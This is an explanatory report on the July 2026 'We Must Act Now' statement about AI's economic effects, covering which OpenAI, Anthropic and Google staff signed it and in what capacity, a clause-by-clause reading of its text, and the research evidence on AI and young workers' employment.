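# Staff of frontier AI companies and public calls for government action on AI's economic effects

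## Who speaks for a frontier AI developer, and in what capacity?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory). Employees of all three take part in the public debate over how AI will affect jobs, wages and growth. On 13 July 2026 some of them signed "We Must Act Now", a short statement by more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives urging preparation for a possible economic transformation. They signed in their own names, as the news site Silicon Canals pointed out, and the companies did not sign. Employees of these firms may speak as company representatives, experts or private citizens, and press coverage often does not specify which.

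### Why people listen

Governments listen because they lack information. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher who now runs an organisation concerned with AI and workers, told the Washington Post that lawmakers are reluctant to act without more data on AI's effect on jobs (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). The developers hold some of that data. Anthropic describes its in-house think tank, the Anthropic Institute, as having "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". Officials have begun to ask developers to share it. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports that a new public institute on AI and work planned a working group with Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories.

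In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Angelo (2026) mentioned the warning a year later in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*. Tiku cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 49 percent of Americans said they were "very concerned" about AI's role in the economy.

To investors, forecasts about jobs are also forecasts about revenue. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Spoken Goods, a podcast summary, an essay by the firm Citrini Research predicting massive job losses has already set off a sell-off on Wall Street. Citrini is not an AI developer, so the episode only suggests how a developer's own forecast might affect share prices.

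AI developers know a good deal about what their models can do but less about what employers will do with them, so their closeness to the technology gives them only limited authority on its economic effects. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time, told Tiku that you can't tell from chat records whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker, and that you have to watch a company redesign its workflow to find out.

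The companies have nonetheless quickly built up economics departments. In 2023 Mishkin, two other OpenAI researchers and Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania wrote *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), an early estimate of how much American work language models could affect. The title means that generative pre-trained transformers are general-purpose technologies. In October 2024 OpenAI appointed its first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, a Duke University professor who had coordinated semiconductor policy in the Biden White House (OpenAI, 2024). Anthropic assembled a council of ten outside economic advisers in 2025. In January 2026 Google DeepMind advertised for a "Chief AGI Economist", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence (Business Today, 2026), and in May it hired Alex Imas of the University of Chicago as director of AGI economics.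 Anthropic moved its economists into the new Institute, which began with about 30 people from three research teams, according to The Decoder. It also recruited Chad Jones from Stanford, Anton Korinek from Virginia and Zoë Hitzig from OpenAI. Mishkin left OpenAI in May 2026.

### Four kinds of speech

A company position is a policy proposal or endorsement that the company itself issues. The byline usually shows whether a text comes from the company. For example, the announcement of Chatterji's appointment lists "OpenAI" as its only author. Management approves such a text, and it commits the company in the sense that legislators and journalists can criticize the company for later acting against it, though the company can still change its position. At Anthropic, a Public Policy team under Sarah Heck handles subjects on which the company has "defined priorities and perspectives". Anthropic's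 examples include export controls, model transparency and energy costs, but not jobs. Research on jobs belongs to the Institute, under the co-founder Jack Clark.

An executive's personal essay formally has a different standing, because the executive approves it and is the only person it binds. This distinction matters less for a chief executive, who can turn his opinions into company policy. Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay on the benefits of powerful AI, on his own website in October 2024. Anthropic later cited the essay in the Institute's launch announcement to explain what it meant by "extremely powerful AI". Outsiders also give these essays considerable weight. When the law firm CMS (2026) looked for earlier public statements to set beside "We Must Act Now", it chose a papal encyclical and a 38-page essay by Amodei.

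In-house economists publish research under their own names and answer for its methods, as they would at a university. The research does not commit their employer to any policy. "GPTs are GPTs" appears on OpenAI's website with its four authors' names and affiliations, as it would in a journal. But these economists also have other duties. OpenAI's job advertisement *Economist*, which the company files under Finance, lists academic papers and briefings as well as "applicable takeaways across policy, product, and our organization", and offers a salary of $266,000 to $385,000 plus equity. According to a copy of an earlier OpenAI advertisement, the work included helping with "thought leadership for OpenAI". Anthropic's economists also help evaluate the company's pricing and product decisions, according to its job advertisement *Research Economist, Economic Research*.

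It is harder to tell from outside who approves this research. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of several AI firms, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. Carson declined to name the firms. If he is right, some companies decide whether a paper is published, even where they leave the conclusions to the researchers, so readers see only the papers that were approved.

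An employee's signature on a joint statement commits the company least. A staff signatory is a current employee or executive who endorses a shared text, usually a short one, in their own name and without binding the employer. Silicon Canals notes that the signatures on "We Must Act Now" do not oblige any company to disclose effects on labour, slow a deployment, pay for workers' adjustment or support a particular law. It is unclear whether any employer cleared its employees' signatures beforehand. The organisers' launch announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), does not mention clearance.

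In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), another statement from the same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The list of signatories gives their job titles and includes Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist, OpenAI. OpenAI also issued its own text, which thezvi quotes in a survey of who signed, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. This suggests that Pachocki's signature did not commit the company, since OpenAI would otherwise hardly have needed a second text.

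A signature also stays with the person who signed when they leave the company. Jeff Dean signed "We Must Act Now" while he was Google's chief scientist. Within weeks, Google announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he was leaving after 27 years to start an independent public benefit corporation.

### A finance chief and a professor on leave

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, signed "We Must Act Now" in her own name. Her signature is hard to treat as entirely personal, because a finance chief is one of the few people whose ordinary work is to speak for the company to those who fund it. In 2024, Friar wrote to investors to calm them after three senior executives left OpenAI, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI CFO reassures investors after executive exodus*. Fortune (2026) reported that about a month after signing the statement, she posted on LinkedIn about ChatGPT Work,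 an OpenAI product for office tasks. She wrote that AI does not replace financial rigour or human judgment, and she used "we" when describing OpenAI's dealings with other companies.

The post and the statement are compatible. The post describes what a product does for finance teams today, while the statement concerns what much stronger systems might do to the economy over ten years, including "large-scale job displacement". Friar wrote the post as an officer promoting the company's product, so OpenAI can fairly be held to it. Her signature on the statement does not commit the company, and a legislator would be wrong to cite it as proof that OpenAI supports some measure for displaced workers. The legislator could reasonably say, however, that someone who knows OpenAI's finances thinks large-scale displacement is possible enough to prepare for.

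Anton Korinek's case is more complicated because he has two employers and helped organise the statement he signed. He is a professor in the University of Virginia's economics department and at its Darden School of Business. In 2025 he joined Anthropic's advisory council as an outside adviser. He told Hendrick (2025), in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council*, that his role was to give research guidance and feedback. In 2026 he became an Anthropic employee. Buie-Moltz, in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, gives his title as head of Transformative AI Economic Studies at Anthropic, on leave from Virginia, and adds that the statement reflects the views of its individual signatories.

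Publications describe Korinek's affiliations differently. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab gave both, calling him a professor at Virginia "currently on leave at Anthropic". Silicon Canals introduced him as a University of Virginia economist when naming the organisers and as an Anthropic figure when naming the signatories. Fortune's report on the day of the launch, *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026), called him a University of Virginia economics professor and did not mention his post at Anthropic, so someone who read only that article would have taken him for an outside academic. The article also credits him with the remark about fog, which the organisers' announcement attributes to Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR.

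Korinek's views predate his job at Anthropic, which suggests that the company was not speaking through him. In 2024, before he had any post there, he wrote a research agenda with two of his later co-organisers, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, that described the need to study AI's economic effects as urgent. He made much the same case in a keynote at Darden in December 2025, so his opinion was on record when Anthropic hired him. Even so, he now draws his salary from a company with a large stake in how governments respond, and he may owe it confidentiality. The organisers were probably right to say that he signed as an individual and as an expert with an interest in the matter, and not for Anthropic.

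The other organisers also have some ties to the industry. Cunningham used to be an economist at OpenAI, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. In disclosures published by the NBER, the American economists' research bureau, Agrawal reports shares in technology companies and two board seats, and Brynjolfsson's laboratory gets part of its funding from industry. These ties are weaker than employment, but they mean that "independent" and "industry" are matters of degree in this field, and that a signatory's affiliations are more informative than either label.

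### The economic vocabulary

Several terms recur in almost everything these people sign or publish, and ordinary usage blurs most of them.

Job displacement is the loss of jobs because machines do the work, whether or not the workers later find other jobs. If a bank ends its contract with a call centre and uses an AI agent to handle customer enquiries instead, the call-centre staff who lose their jobs are displaced, even if they all have other jobs by the following month. A forecast of large displacement therefore does not necessarily imply mass unemployment.

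A technology complements workers if it raises demand for their labour and substitutes for them if it lowers that demand. The same tool can complement some workers and substitute for others. In Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*, the technology journalist Casey Newton notes that US job postings in software development had risen 15 percent since Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, and that senior roles made up 71 percent of the increase. Newton infers that AI is doing the work of juniors while creating jobs for their seniors. The figures don't show that AI is replacing juniors, since substitution would show up as a fall in postings and the other 29 percent of the increase was in roles below senior level. If AI caused the rise at all, it looks like a strong complement to senior programmers and a weak one to the rest.

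AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. They separate tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up this much from tasks that would need extra software built around the model. An occupation might have ten equally important tasks: two that need only a chatbot, four that need extra software and four that AI does not help with. Its exposure is 20 percent counting only the chatbot-alone tasks, 60 percent counting both kinds in full, and 40 percent under the measure Eloundou and colleagues prefer, which gives the software-dependent tasks half weight.

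The choice of measure greatly changes the headline figure. On the narrowest count, about 3 percent of American workers had more than half their tasks exposed, while on the broadest, up to 49 percent had at least half exposed. The well-known 19 percent figure comes from the half-weight measure. None of these figures is a forecast of job loss, and the paper's definition of exposure does not distinguish between technology that helps workers and technology that displaces them. The authors also admit that their method produced some odd results, including a fairly high score for barbers. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has since compared five rival measures and found, Lichtenberg reports, that they disagree most about the jobs most often described as at risk, such as telemarketers and tax preparers.

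Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition goes back to Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) adopt it in *The Economics of Transformative AI* because it is based on the size and speed of the economic change. AGI usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, regardless of its effect on the economy. One threshold the three economists discuss is real output growth of 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the average of the industrial age. An economy growing at that rate doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent.

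Some economists define transformative AI differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the term only to AI that can perform every economically valuable task better than humans, without human help. An AI that tripled the growth rate but left plumbing and nursing to people might meet Karnofsky's definition but would not meet this one. Someone who signs a statement about "transformative AI" in Karnofsky's sense is therefore not necessarily predicting the end of paid work.

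## What does the "We Must Act Now" statement say, and who at the AI companies signed it?

"We Must Act Now" uses the phrase "transformative AI" once, without defining it. The statement is 88 words long, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy*. It has four sentences under three numbered points, with no appendix or longer report. The first three sentences describe what could happen, and the last describes what people must do about it.

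### The text, clause by clause

The statement opens with the sentence "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." Because of the word "may", a signatory only has to think this possible, whether they put the chance at one in ten or nine in ten. The statement doesn't define "radically". The Next Web reports that Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, still doubts that AI will move as fast as its promoters claim. He could nonetheless sign this sentence alongside people who build the models. Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, declined to sign the statement but did not object to its opening. He wrote in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* that he would probably have chosen a stronger verb.

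The statement then says that more powerful AI could change the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution" and in "a vastly shorter time frame". Signatories accept both the scale and the speed as possibilities. The scale is slightly above Karnofsky's threshold for transformative AI, which a change as large as the Industrial Revolution would meet. But the organisers don't specify how to measure the change, so one signatory may be thinking of output growth and another of the share of people who have to change occupation.

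The speed matters more for policy. Historians often date Britain's Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to 1840, so a comparable change over 20 years would take a quarter of the time. Korinek went further in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's launch announcement, saying that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt, but "AI may give us only a few years." Silicon Canals explains that even a good change would be a problem at this speed, because schools, unions and legislatures are slow to revise curricula, negotiate and pass laws, and all of them first need to know which work is changing. McAfee accepted the size of the transformation but not the speed, because he does not believe AI will transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030. Signatories don't have to believe that either, because the statement's "could" also applies to the time frame, and the 2030 date is McAfee's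 own.

The third sentence names one risk, "large-scale job displacement", and one opportunity, "major gains in living standards". Signing does not commit a person to predicting lasting unemployment, or to saying which outcome is likelier or would matter more. McAfee disliked that the risk came before the gain. His own rewrite states the gains first, as certainties ("will bring"), and then the harms.

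This sentence leaves out who would receive the gains, though the organisers raised the subject in the launch announcement. Brynjolfsson spoke there of "prosperity for the many, not just the few", and Agrawal warned that AI might severely concentrate wealth. The statement itself comes near the subject only in its closing words, "benefits society". An OpenAI or Anthropic employee who signed it has therefore taken no view on whether AI companies should share their profits.

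The statement's last sentence switches from "may" and "could" to "must". "Economists, policymakers and technology leaders" must act now, first "to understand the economics of transformative AI" and also to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that push AI "in a direction that complements humans". The organisers did not divide this work among the three groups, so an executive who signs accepts a share in all of it, including building guardrails that might constrain the executive's own company.

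Steering, in this debate, means using incentives, rules or public money to push AI development towards tools that complement workers. A tax system that favours capital over wages makes it cheaper to replace an employee with software. A government could steer by changing those taxes, or by funding research into tools that make nurses or electricians more productive. The statement uses "humans" where economists would normally write "workers", which allows a broader reading. If an AI tutor replaces a teacher and helps the pupils, it substitutes for labour in the economist's sense, but a signatory could still say that it complements humans.

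The call to steer AI is the most substantial thing a signatory agrees to. McAfee's rewrite keeps the call to understand the economics but replaces the call to steer with one to build "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" to whatever AI brings. People who think governments should wait for the effects and then deal with them could sign his version, but could not consistently sign the original, which asks for action on the technology's direction before its effects are known.

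The statement's move from "could" to "must" also depends on a premise that its 88 words do not contain. A possible event, even a huge one, calls for action today only if preparing takes a long time or does much less harm than being unprepared. Korinek supplied this premise in the launch announcement, saying that societies cannot improvise institutions in the middle of the transformation and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". On those grounds, a person can sign even if they think a transformation is unlikely, much as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. But anyone who thinks early rules do more harm than late ones should not sign, however powerful they expect AI to become.

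### What the organisers left out

"We Must Act Now" does not name any policy, as Poets&Quants (2026) noted on the day of the launch. Lichtenberg described it as neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions. It contains no forecast of employment or wages. The only period it mentions is the ten years in its opening sentence, which apply to what AI may be able to do. It calls for action "now" but sets no deadline for completing anything. As Silicon Canals points out, the signatories also leave open who would pay for retraining and what AI companies would have to disclose, and they do not ask for a pause in development.

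*Pacing the Frontier* is more specific than "We Must Act Now". Its signatories asked one government to support one project, so anyone can check later whether that government did. Readers can't check the response to "We Must Act Now" in this way, because almost any research programme, tax reform or new agency would count.

Brynjolfsson's aims were narrower than the text suggests. In remarks to the New York Times quoted by Platformer, he said that he wanted economists and policymakers to take AI's disruptive potential more seriously, and that better data was among his highest priorities. The statement does not mention data, though the word "understand" would cover it.

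The organisers won broad agreement by keeping the text "tight and vague", according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. The signatories range from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and include Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo, who have both held senior government posts. Taking a position on a particular tax would probably have lost the organisers signatures from one side or the other. But the vagueness also put some people off. The economics writer Noah Smith refused to sign partly because he expected readers to associate him with whatever specific proposals the organisers might publish later.

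### How the organisers wrote it

All four organisers are economists. Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which hosts the statement. Agrawal teaches at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, and Cunningham works at METR. Korinek works at Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, and did so while he helped to organise the statement, which is addressed partly to such companies. Buie-Moltz traces many of the statement's ideas to a discussion at Virginia's Darden School the year before.

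The organisers gathered at least some of the early signatures through personal contacts. Brynjolfsson wrote to McAfee, his friend and co-author, and a friend of Smith's asked Smith. Acemoglu was a more surprising recruit, because he and Brynjolfsson have disagreed sharply in public over how much AI will raise productivity. He agreed to sign only after changes to the text. In a post that Smith quotes in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, Acemoglu wrote that the organisers had approached him and that he "had a hand in revising it", adding, "I did not feel like I could sign the initial version".

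Acemoglu did not say which words he had changed. Smith thinks he probably added the part about steering. This is plausible, because Acemoglu gave the ending as his most important reason for signing, and steering is the main idea of *Power and Progress*, his book with Simon Johnson, who also signed. But Brynjolfsson had been moving towards the same view without him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, reports that Acemoglu is pleased that Brynjolfsson has increasingly called for redirecting AI towards tools that complement people. The organisers' draft may already have had a sentence about complementing humans, which Acemoglu may have sharpened, or he may have objected to something else. Smith's guess cannot be confirmed without the earlier draft.

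Acemoglu reads the statement's ending in a way that some of his fellow signatories are unlikely to share. In a post that Axios quotes, he wrote that the industry's current focus on AGI is "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans ...". OpenAI's declared mission is to build AGI and make it benefit everyone. The sentence about steering AI is worded broadly enough that an OpenAI researcher who signs it may mean better use of the systems OpenAI is building, while Acemoglu means building different ones.

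### The company signatories

On launch day the signatory page listed ten people affiliated with Anthropic and six affiliated with OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers*. Silicon Canals gives the most names from the public list, and The Decoder and Fortune (2026) confirm several of them. Lichtenberg reported, without giving names, that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. OpenAI's chief economist is Chatterji, and Anthropic's is evidently Peter McCrory, who leads the company's economics work.

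| Employer | Signatory | Role | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jack Clark | Co-founder, head of the Anthropic Institute | Silicon Canals, Fortune, The Decoder |
| Anthropic | Peter McCrory | Head of economics | Silicon Canals |
| Anthropic | Anton Korinek | Head of Transformative AI Economic Studies, co-organiser | Silicon Canals |
| Anthropic | Maxim Massenkoff | Economist | Silicon Canals |
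| Anthropic | Zoë Hitzig | Economist, formerly at OpenAI | Silicon Canals |
| OpenAI | Sarah Friar | Chief financial officer | Silicon Canals, Fortune, The Decoder |
| OpenAI | Ronnie Chatterji | Chief economist | Silicon Canals |
| OpenAI | Noam Brown | AI researcher | Silicon Canals, The Decoder |
| OpenAI | Boaz Barak | AI researcher, also a Harvard professor | Silicon Canals |
| OpenAI | Dean Ball | Former White House adviser on AI | Silicon Canals |
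| OpenAI Foundation | Wojciech Zaremba | Co-founder of OpenAI | The Decoder |
| Google | Jeff Dean | Senior vice-president and chief scientist | Silicon Canals, Fortune, The Decoder |
| Google DeepMind | Michiel Bakker | AI researcher | Silicon Canals |

The table's OpenAI names match PYMNTS's count of six if Zaremba is included. He is listed under the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, so whether he counts as staff depends on how one treats the foundation. The table names only five of the ten Anthropic signatories.

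Four of the five named Anthropic signatories study the economy for a living, and Clark oversees the institute where Anthropic does that research. OpenAI's group is more mixed, with a finance chief and two people who work on the models. Brown is known for programs that beat professionals at poker, and Barak is a theoretical computer scientist. The statement's opening sentence, on what AI may become, is closest to Brown and Barak's expertise. Chatterji and McCrory are better placed to judge the sentences on the economy.

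Several well-known technology figures on the list no longer work for a frontier AI developer, or never did. Eric Schmidt once ran Google and is now chief executive of the rocket company Relativity Space. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist before becoming executive chairman of the start-up Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla are venture capitalists. Fortune also lists Yahoo co-founder Jerry Yang.

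Silicon Canals names no chief executive of a frontier AI developer among the signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI was almost certainly not on the list at launch, since six other people make up the total for OpenAI's signatories. The evidence on Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is less direct, but journalists who named Clark and Dean would hardly have left out Amodei and Hassabis if they had signed.

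They may have agreed with the statement even though they did not sign it. Amodei's 2025 warning about entry-level jobs went well beyond anything in it. But the timing may have been awkward. The Next Web notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had spent the days before the launch softening their forecasts of job losses. A chief executive's signature would also have looked like a company position, which a chief economist's does not.

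### Counting the signatures

The organisers announced more than 200 signatories on 13 July 2026. Two days later Forbes (2026) reported close to 1,800 endorsers, and Axios reported a number "approaching 2,000". The Axios figure is the latest press count, but the organisers keep a running list online and the total may have grown since.

The list grew ninefold in two days, so the organisers had probably opened it to the public after a launch with invited names. PYMNTS's totals for Anthropic and OpenAI cover only the launch list and leave out any employees who signed later. With Dean and Bakker added, those totals come to 18 people, just under a tenth of the launch signatories. Poets&Quants found 40 business school professors on the same list. "We Must Act Now" was an economists' statement that a few company insiders joined, whereas more than a thousand company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

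Reports also differ on the number of Nobel laureates. *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026), a Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg ran at 7:23 a.m. New York time on launch day, gave 15. Lichtenberg gave 16 at 9:44 a.m., matching the Stanford announcement, and an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald attributed that number to the Stanford lab. A day later, Fortune gave 15 laureates and "almost 200" signatories.

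None of these outlets explains the difference. Most likely, one laureate signed late and some reporters worked from an advance copy of the list. Fortune's lower total of signatories fits that explanation, but Reuters reported more than 200 signatories and still counted 15 laureates. A miscount is also possible. Sixteen is the better figure because it comes from the people who kept the list.

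## Does the evidence on jobs support acting now?

Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped organise "We Must Act Now", also leads the best-known study of AI's effect on American jobs. The study finds no sign that AI has reduced employment across the economy, but it does find that young people hold fewer jobs in the occupations where AI can do the most. Researchers using other data find a weaker version of that pattern, or none.

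### The payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The August 2026 revision covers the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers divide occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the half-weight measure of Eloundou and colleagues, and compare how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

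Across all ages, employment in the sample grew about 6 percent over that period, and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if employment there had grown as it did in the less exposed occupations, and the headline figure of 19 percent is the difference between 89 and 110 as a share of 110. About half of the gap therefore reflects growth in the less exposed jobs. The same calculation gave 15 percent with data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

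Employers opened the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed. Mass dismissals would have had the opposite effect. The decline in employment also varies with how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether users mostly hand a task over to Claude or work through it with Claude. Where handing over is more common by one standard deviation, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 10 percent more. Working through tasks with Claude has no such link to employment among the young, and is associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

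The researchers call these findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused. Education is the main reason for caution. When they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it shrinks from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, this adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger figure is fairer. The smaller figure is fairer if the pandemic damaged students' skills or if demand for graduates weakened for some other reason unrelated to AI.

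Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet were among the early critics, according to Fortune (2026). They pointed to interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap almost unchanged. But that sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected offices. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is a better answer to the Google economists.

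ADP's payroll records also show a larger gap than the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's annual household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the records show a gap of 13 points, while the survey shows about 2, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They diverge in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its respondents. ADP's sample also leans towards large firms, so its records would show a loss of jobs if young people found work at small firms instead. The direction of the finding is fairly secure for white-collar industries, but 19 percent probably overstates the national gap.

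### What counts as exposed

These results depend on how researchers decide which occupations are exposed to AI. Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks in early 2023, before AI agents could carry out long tasks by themselves, and their ratings do not account for whether any employer uses AI for the task. For instance, they rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, though Anthropic had never seen anyone use Claude for it.

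In early 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, built a measure called observed exposure, which takes into account actual use of AI. They start from a government database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations, and keep the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up. A task counts as covered if it turns up often enough in work-related use of Claude. It counts fully if Claude does it alone and half if a person does it with Claude's help. They then average across the tasks in each occupation, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it.

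In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude's users covered only 33 percent. Programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, while 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. Observed exposure covers only one company's product, so it does not include, for example, a firm's use of ChatGPT to automate its call centre.

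In a post for Apollo (2026), Torsten Slok complains that economists use the word "exposure" for several different quantities. Of the five measures he compares, two record how people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The other three, as Lichtenberg lists them, draw on experts' judgements of which skills AI could replace, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. Slok argues that these three give higher figures because they ignore whether AI is worth its cost to an employer. The measures agree about hairdressers and dancers but not about the jobs thought to be at risk. In a follow-up for Apollo, Slok suggests this is because the at-risk jobs mix tasks that AI can do with tasks that are hard to automate.

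Slok's objection damages claims about single occupations, because a telemarketer can't learn from an exposure score whether the job is at risk. The objection does less damage to the payroll study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison with other measures of exposure and still found that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 10 to 13 percent. But the results may be similar partly because all the measures separate graduates' desk jobs from manual work, which brings back the problem of education.

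*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) matched Anthropic's usage data to 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found slower wage growth in occupations where people used AI more, and no effect on employment. The payroll study found nearly the reverse, a change in employment with little change in base pay. The two results can be only partly reconciled, because Edlich and Slok did not focus on young workers.

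### Other studies of workers and firms

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, studies whether the mix of occupations is changing. Brookings explained when the first edition appeared in 2025 that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs at greatest risk. The lab found that the mix stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In June 2026 it reported that measures of AI usage "show no connection to changes in employment or unemployment", as quoted by Platformer. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the lab's 14 October update reached the same result. This does not contradict the payroll study, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and even a steep fall in their employment barely changes the overall mix.

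Massenkoff and McCrory looked at unemployment because an unemployed person wants a job and has not found one. Using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, they compared the most exposed quarter of workers with those whose exposure score is zero. The gap in unemployment between the two groups has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that their method would detect a rise of about 1 percentage point in the exposed group relative to the other. It would therefore have detected a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3 to 6 percent, but it might miss a slower rise.

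They also found tentative evidence of the pattern in the payroll data. The share of young workers starting a job in an exposed occupation each month is about 14 percent lower than in 2022, though the difference is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 show no such decline. Some of the young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their old ones, taken different ones or gone back to college.

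Two papers from September 2026 measure new graduates' outcomes differently, and their results seem to conflict. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June, July and August 2026, when they thought workplace use of AI might finally be wide enough to matter. New graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but are not officially unemployed did not change this result. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent for new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. If a computer science graduate takes a shop job, the first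 paper counts them as employed, while the Census paper also captures their lower earnings. The Census paper also separates graduates by subject, so it can find losses that an average over all graduates would hide.

The evidence that AI replaces labour is stronger at the level of single firms. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) finds that the most affected businesses replaced each dollar of labour with about three cents of spending on AI. Such savings don't have to reduce total employment, because demand for people who deploy and maintain AI systems may grow faster than firms replace other workers. In Noahpinion, Smith cites a study in which companies that adopted AI hired more than others in their industry.

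### Unemployment, layoffs and labour's share

The national unemployment rate shows no jobs crisis. It was 4.1 percent in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and has stayed below 5 percent since September 2021.

Layoffs that employers blame on AI have risen fast from a low base. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 75,321 announced job cuts in November, the most for that month since 2022 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers attributed 20,992 of these, or 28 percent, to AI. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, up 160 percent on a year earlier, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). That is fewer than one in a thousand American jobs. Announced cuts from all causes fell 41 percent over the same months.

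These are also employers' own explanations, and Platformer's Casey Newton notes that companies often have an incentive to lie about why they eliminate a job. An executive who has hired too many people may prefer to blame the cuts on a new technology. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) similarly reported in October that labour data did not support the employers' explanations. The count includes planned cuts as well as actual dismissals. Procter & Gamble, one of the companies in CFi.CN's account, intends to shrink its supply-chain workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

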